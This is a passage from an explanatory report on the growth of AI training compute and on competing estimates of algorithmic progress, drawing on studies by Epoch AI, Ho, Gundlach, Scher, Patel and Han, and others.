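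Lohn and Musser were right about the rate. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used roughly a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's. GPT-4 used about a quarter of the compute that the trend had implied for the end of 2021, and it came out more than a year later. The slowdown had begun several years before Lohn and Musser wrote. Epoch AI dates it to 2018, give or take a year or so. One possible reason is that early deep learning experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so researchers could expand them quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

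The rest of the forecast was less accurate. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend far more on algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and they reported doubts about whether engineers could spread a transformer over many more chips. Their example of the difficulty was Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 4,480 chips in 2021. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 much faster chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and built a cluster of 100,000 later that year. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from a follow-up study, described demand for the largest models as apparently slowing, but compute for frontier models kept growing four- or fivefold a year. Lohn and Musser's prediction that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly held up better than their recommendation to look elsewhere for progress.

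### Where the growth came from

In money terms, growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in the compute that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Measured in doublings, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter. The match with the fivefold trend is partly luck, because the price figure covers only the years since 2023. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An earlier study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that costs had grown by a factor of only 2.4 a year since 2016. It also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies would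 spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. Bengio and colleagues estimate half that for a frontier run in 2026.

At these rates, each tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months and costs about six times as much as the one before. If budgets had stayed flat and developers had relied only on cheaper chips, each tenfold increase would have taken almost six years. The steady fall in loss that scaling laws predict has therefore depended mainly on companies' willingness to spend more on each increase.

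Epoch AI used 63 frontier models released since 2018 to divide the same growth among more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Among the ten largest models at any time, more chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs about a third and faster chips roughly a quarter. Among the top five, more chips contributed 48%. The breakdown ignores utilisation, which may have improved by about 10% a year, because only 22 models had usable figures. Epoch AI also estimates that runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which would account for about a fifth of the growth if compute grew fivefold a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer cannot usefully train one model for years.

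The items in the two breakdowns don't correspond one to one. Buying more chips and running them for longer both count as spending, and so does part of the gain from faster chips, because newer chips usually cost more. A FLOP is also not quite a constant unit. Chip makers have made chips faster largely by using fewer digits per number, and Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Lohn and Musser calculated that Nvidia's 2020 A100 offered only 5% more full-precision computation per dollar than its 2017 predecessor.

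### One run, one company and the whole world

The compute in a training run is the total number of operations it performs, while the compute a company or the world has is its stock of chips. Researchers measure that stock in H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for the last figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over those two years. The estimates for the other companies at the end of 2025 are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's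 AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are particularly wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and other products.

The five laboratories together had about 6 million H100-equivalents. According to the AI Index, the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, because new chips take months to install. The five laboratories used between a little over a third and about half of the total, depending on the count.

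Even the largest training runs are small relative to these chip stocks. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have repeated Grok 4's training in just over eight days, if they could all have been used together to train one model. So a company that trains a smaller model than the trend implies may have chosen to use its chips for something else.

### How developers divide their compute

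Companies rarely report this split, and the available figures are in dollars. Epoch AI derived its 2024 figures for OpenAI from press accounts of investor documents, and its breakdown for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings.

| Developer | Period | Compute for research and training | Compute for inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
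| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

AI companies spend only a minority of their research and training money on the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

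Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation, which would explain MiniMax's higher share. The evidence for this is thin. MiniMax also makes a video generator, Hailuo, and excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers the company's share to about 12%. That figure is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

In 2018 OpenAI chose to track the compute used to train a single model because this seemed most likely to show how powerful the best models were. That measure now leaves out most of a developer's compute spending, and it can change at a different rate from the developer's total compute. OpenAI's stock of chips more than quadrupled in 2025, but the share of its compute spending that went to research and training fell from about three quarters to a half. Its compute for research and training therefore grew roughly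 threefold, if it divided its chip use in about the same proportions as its spending. Part of that compute goes into finding methods that need fewer operations to reach the same result, and a record of FLOP per model does not capture those improvements.

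## Estimates of algorithmic progress from past models

Researchers measure the effect of better methods as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is 3. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain.

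If methods improve threefold a year while the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (3 × 5). With the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla formula, reducible loss would then fall by nearly 40% a year, compared with 25% from the extra physical compute alone.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the full paper behind OpenAI's 44-fold figure for AlexNet, explained effective compute as the compute that researchers in 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018 by scaling up their own. They could have used more parameters and data and done some tuning, but would have had no cleverer ideas. The compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold over those years and training efficiency improved 25-fold, so the paper estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times.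 Nobody in 2012 could have run that experiment, so the efficiency gain has to be estimated by comparing models that people did train.

The definition fits distilled models poorly, because developers train them on the outputs of a larger model. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only that 3% gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. A company whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP can distil it into a cheaper model that is nearly as capable, but it can't use distillation to get a better model with the same 10^25 FLOP.

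Distillation therefore helps developers catch up with the frontier more than it helps anyone advance it. Researchers can directly observe the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models improve because of better methods. Measuring it requires guessing how older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with them.

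### Following the cheapest model at a fixed score

The simplest method is to choose a score and track the least compute anyone had needed to reach it by each date. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five predictions for 79.1% of test images. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. This means compute efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year.

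Hernandez and Brown gave no interval for their estimate, but their own checks show that it is sensitive to small changes. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the estimated efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Rates also differed between tasks, with a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation.

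Estimates also depend on the score that models are required to reach. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that older models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Epoch AI found that estimates could vary about tenfold for this reason. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was probably too low, because it starts with AlexNet and leaves out any gain from AlexNet itself.

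Aaron Scher applied the fixed-score method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 57-fold a year on an average of the lines using weights that Scher chose by judgement.

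Most of these lines are based on fewer than ten models, and the line for one capability level falls 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The field's methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Ho describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year.

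One critic objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim that these two models drove the result. A harder objection to answer is that catching up with Grok or Llama may be much easier than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, in which case an average over both groups describes neither. The data also leave out some efficient models whose compute is secret. If OpenAI's o1 had been included with a plausible compute estimate, the line that begins with Grok 3 would probably have started lower and fallen less steeply.

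Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 46-fold a year. However, the newer model generated roughly seven times as many tokens to complete the same index, so part of the compute saved in training was used at inference instead. The fixed-score method doesn't count this extra inference compute.

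### Fitting compute, date and performance together

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, datasets and scores on three standard collections of text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and data become more useful every year:

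L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. They left out the irreducible loss because they could not determine it from their data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at the rate a + b. Their preferred fit puts a + b at 0.99, which means the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold reduction in compute each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rounds this to between two and six times a year. Ho has since recalculated the interval with updated data as 1.5 to 64 times a year.

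Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods. They also estimate that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46.

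This equation assumes that every laboratory has the same methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between laboratories, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes part of their advantage to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods had a moderate positive correlation with data use, and as 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative.

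There is good evidence that laboratories differ in compute efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others when training smaller models, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied.

Whitfill roughly estimates the size of the error from β. The fit shows how fast loss falls each year with the amount of data held fixed. This equals β × b, so dividing it by β gives b. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed but about 0.04 in the fit of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which would make b about nine times too high. If the whole rate of algorithmic progress were corrected by that factor, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years.

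Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. A rate that slow is also hard to believe. Ho points to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on the MMLU exam questions. That comparison implies a two- to fivefold gain each year, although OpenAI may have used larger models to help train gpt-oss-20b. The objection is still serious, because the published interval leaves out a large source of error.

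Two later studies reduce the problem by estimating the value of compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes that difficulty. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

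capability = k × ln F + b

Here b measures the quality of a model's methods, and k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln F. The average k across three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each, was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would require ln F to increase by 0.297/0.168, so the yearly gain from better methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

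This figure is fragile because it depends on dividing by k. Llama 2 implies a 4-fold annual gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, because extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. Across the three families, their intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. The figure also rests on twelve Llama models, which provide little evidence for a claim about the whole industry. Fitting k to all models instead gives a 2.7-fold annual gain, an ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold, and the fixed-score method gives anything from 2-fold to 400-fold depending on the capability level.

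Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with METR's time horizon. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute. If that holds generally, then:

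growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

All three growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the slope within a model family. Once γ is known, growth in algorithmic efficiency can be calculated as the remainder from the growth of the horizon and of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (Ho lists an interval of 2 to 40). They consider the supporting evidence limited because it comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Correcting for how each model split its compute between size and data removes part of the flattening.

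### What prices add

Researchers can use prices to estimate algorithmic progress without knowing how much compute was used to train each model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them between April 2024 and late 2025. They used the cost of the whole test rather than the price per token because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but still expensive to use.

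Among models that set a record for score or price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and competing providers sell close to cost, and subtracted a 30% yearly fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3-fold a year on both benchmarks. The gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared when they included open-weight models that had set no record.

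*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools this result with the training estimates because the two roughly agree. The agreement is encouraging, but falling prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, and a company can reduce that compute by overtraining a small model, which takes more compute to train.

| Measure of performance | Models from | Gain per year | Interval |
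|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| Prediction of text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (Scher's own 80% range around a best guess of 20) |
| Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Length of software tasks | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
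| Price of a given benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%) |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different kinds of progress. The 2.7-fold figure deliberately excludes post-training, so it understates total progress in methods. Early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. The studies that use benchmark scores or task lengths include some of the benefit of post-training, but their compute estimates mostly count only pre-training. A company that improves its model by using a lot of compute for reinforcement learning therefore appears to have found a better method that needed no extra compute. This bias probably grew over the period, because companies expanded post-training fastest towards the end.

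Developers also train for the benchmarks that people watch, which could make recent models look more efficient than they are. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published its own scores with benchmarks that none had reported. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test can't rule out that developers train for a whole type of question, which would raise scores on both groups.

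A lack of data makes these estimates even less certain. A model is useful for these studies only if researchers know its release date, its training compute and its score on a benchmark that was neither too easy nor too hard for models released several years apart. Companies keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful that long. Better methods and larger training runs have also usually arrived together, so even a big dataset would leave some doubt about which caused an improvement.

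### A best guess of ten times a year

Ho, who was lead author on two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026. He found error bars from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and wouldn't defend any exact figure. His best guess, including post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he warned that this guess might change from day to day. He trusts the general conclusion that the gain is several-fold because different methods all support it.

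A tenfold gain in efficiency per year seems high for new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly millionfold difference in efficiency between two models of broadly similar design. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data and from a few methods that save more compute in larger runs.

How much this wide range affects a forecast depends on whether physical compute keeps growing. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold.

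| Gain from methods per year | Physical compute constant | Physical compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 50 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |

With fivefold growth in training compute, the ends of Ho's interval are less than two years apart. If companies stopped increasing their training runs, the gap would be more than eight years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which matches the slowest case in the right-hand column, and calls this estimate conservative.

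The calculation treats the two growth rates as independent, but they may not be, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built a model in which halving the growth rate of a company's research and training compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they expect AI systems to succeed at month-long software tasks 50% of the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

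For regulation, the rate of catch-up matters more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this rate from 3 to 60 times a year and warns that rules based on training compute weaken as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^23 after ten years at the bottom of Ho's range and after 21 months at the top. A government that set a threshold in FLOP would have to keep lowering it and would not know how quickly to do so.

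Ho's higher figure also affects the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Earlier analyses often assumed a gain of 3 times a year. A tenfold gain is about twice as many doublings, so the same past research effort would appear twice as productive, which makes runaway improvement look more likely. Ho nevertheless thought it less likely than before. If much of the measured gain depended on ever larger training runs, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not reproduce it just by doing more research.

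## Experiments that trace where algorithmic gains come from

Estimates from past models give a rate of progress but don't identify the inventions behind it. Researchers can look for those inventions with ablations, in which they switch one component of a modern model back to its older form, train both versions, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the new component's compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying the gains of all the known improvements should give roughly the total estimated from past models.

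In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain up to 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from a statistical fit. Their ablations on small models, combined with results from the wider literature, explained a gain of less than 100-fold.

### Taking a modern model apart

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. The table gives the gain from each newer component.

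| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

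Normalisation keeps the numbers passing between layers within a stable range, and position encodings represent the order of the tokens. The activation function is a simple non-linear step inside each layer. All of these changes are now standard, but none of them doubled efficiency.

The gains from individual components also overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build what they call a Retro Transformer. Multiplying the four separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that reads text one token at a time. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplication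 predicts 21.7 times. They attribute these gaps to components working best with others of their own generation. Similarly, a Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of the overlap is less certain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, but individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

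Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying by these raises the total from 7.9 to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

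### How an old invention can look like continuing progress

Their proposed answer is that some gains grow with compute. To test this, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each family. They compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Components | Division of compute | Reducible loss falls as |
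|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | current | best split | C^(−0.093) |
| Retro Transformer | four reverted to older forms | best split | C^(−0.089) |
| Kaplan Transformer | as Retro | OpenAI's 2020 advice | calculated, not trained |
| LSTM | pre-2017 | best split | C^(−0.067) |

The modern and Retro Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components introduced after 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. On the fitted curves, it needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its compute-equivalent gain rises with compute.

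A simplified example shows how this can mislead someone measuring progress. Suppose the Transformer has a 50-fold compute advantage over the LSTM at 10^20 FLOP and nobody invents anything afterwards. Training a Transformer with ten times the compute divides its reducible loss by 10^0.093. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times the compute to improve by the same proportion, so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold.

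| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first Transformer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^21 | 50 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 300 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 730 | 1 |

If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would get from the first row to the last in a little over four years. Over that time, a researcher would find that algorithms improved 1.9-fold a year if they compared each new model with an LSTM, but not at all if they compared it with the original Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar projection with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, and find yearly progress of about 63% relative to LSTMs and none relative to Transformers.

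The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is the correction of OpenAI's 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Following that advice wasted little compute at the scale of OpenAI's experiments, but more as models grew. They calculate that correcting it increased compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023. However, they used the faulty coefficients from the original Chinchilla paper, and the corrected ones give a factor of only about 2.3. The calculation also assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

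At that scale, their extrapolated total is:

352 (LSTM to Kaplan Transformer) × 3.7 (better division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The exact total is 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. This total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP and got more than 20,000, a figure that still appears in commentary.

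### The extrapolation

By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, so the headline result extends the LSTM curve five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The fit uses only points above 10^16 FLOP, which leaves roughly a tenfold range of compute to establish the LSTM's slope. Small errors in that slope would change the total substantially. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it.

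The close fit of the curves is weak evidence that they extrapolate well, because OpenAI's 2020 curves also fitted well but extrapolated badly. Gundlach and colleagues may have tuned the LSTM less well at large sizes than at small ones. They tuned its learning rate the same way as the Transformer's and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse, but they acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly studied how to scale LSTMs.

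The models are also tiny by industry standards. Gundlach's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tests proposed changes for a model with 23 billion active parameters. Its engineers try each change on a "ladder" of smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. They disregard differences of less than 5% as noise, and they found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

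The error could go in either direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which mixture-of-experts gains rise with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, the constant factor of 2 is too low, and scale-dependent improvements account for even more of the total.

### The case for better data

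A rival explanation is that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for it. Developers once trained on barely curated web pages, but they now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

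Ho finds the argument strongest for distillation and synthetic data. Compute figures usually leave out the larger model, as with DistilBERT, so the smaller model can look efficient even if its learning algorithm is ordinary.

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits "algorithmic progress" into five categories, one of which is better data. He estimates that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, changes to the learning algorithm itself have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Techniques for handling long inputs are important, but he can't quantify their effect. Gains from engineering for particular hardware are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. The last category covers changes such as reasoning and image input, which give models new abilities instead of making existing ones more efficient.

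Byrnes warns that gains from hardware engineering are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but any estimate of the company's compute that assumes 60% utilisation already includes it.

Byrnes checks his categories against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold difference could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware engineering and 8 from data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. He also argues that distillation is the main reason the price of a given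 level of performance has fallen about threefold a year.

The most direct test so far is Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. They measured performance on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

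Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap considerably. Without overlap, gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

Patel and Han's result is consistent with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Both studies find that changes to the recipe since the first Transformers have brought only modest gains in small models. Patel and Han's comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in Gundlach's total. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from data.

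### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Scale-dependence best explains the record up to 2023, which covers the change of architecture and a huge increase in compute. It explains the years since then poorly. If Transformers stayed the same and only got bigger, the compute needed to reach a fixed score would not fall, but Scher found that it fell about 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The models he compared were nearly all Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the fall. Ho adds that the best models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

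Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may understate the benefits of better data. Byrnes expects those benefits to appear mainly in benchmarks and practical use. Distillation does not account for all of the recent gains. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their study of 38 benchmarks and still estimated a sixfold gain a year, although some of the remaining models may have learned from synthetic text that their developers did not disclose. They had too little data to test whether that rate depends on scale.

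Gains from filtering text may also shrink as models grow. An Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), trained more than 500 models on web pages chosen for their similarity to benchmark questions. Reaching the same performance took 4.7 times as much compute with unfiltered text, and 2.1 times as much with a strong existing filter. The optimal share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, so larger models needed less selection.

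*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that enough compute eliminates the benefit of filtering training data. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the whole sample after many passes through it. Filtering is still useful in practice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice for all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl only at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4.

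The change of architecture therefore seems to explain much of the measured improvement in text prediction up to 2023, while data and post-training probably explain more of the improvement in benchmark scores since then. Nobody has published an experiment that varies architecture and data together near frontier scale.

### Whether algorithms can replace compute

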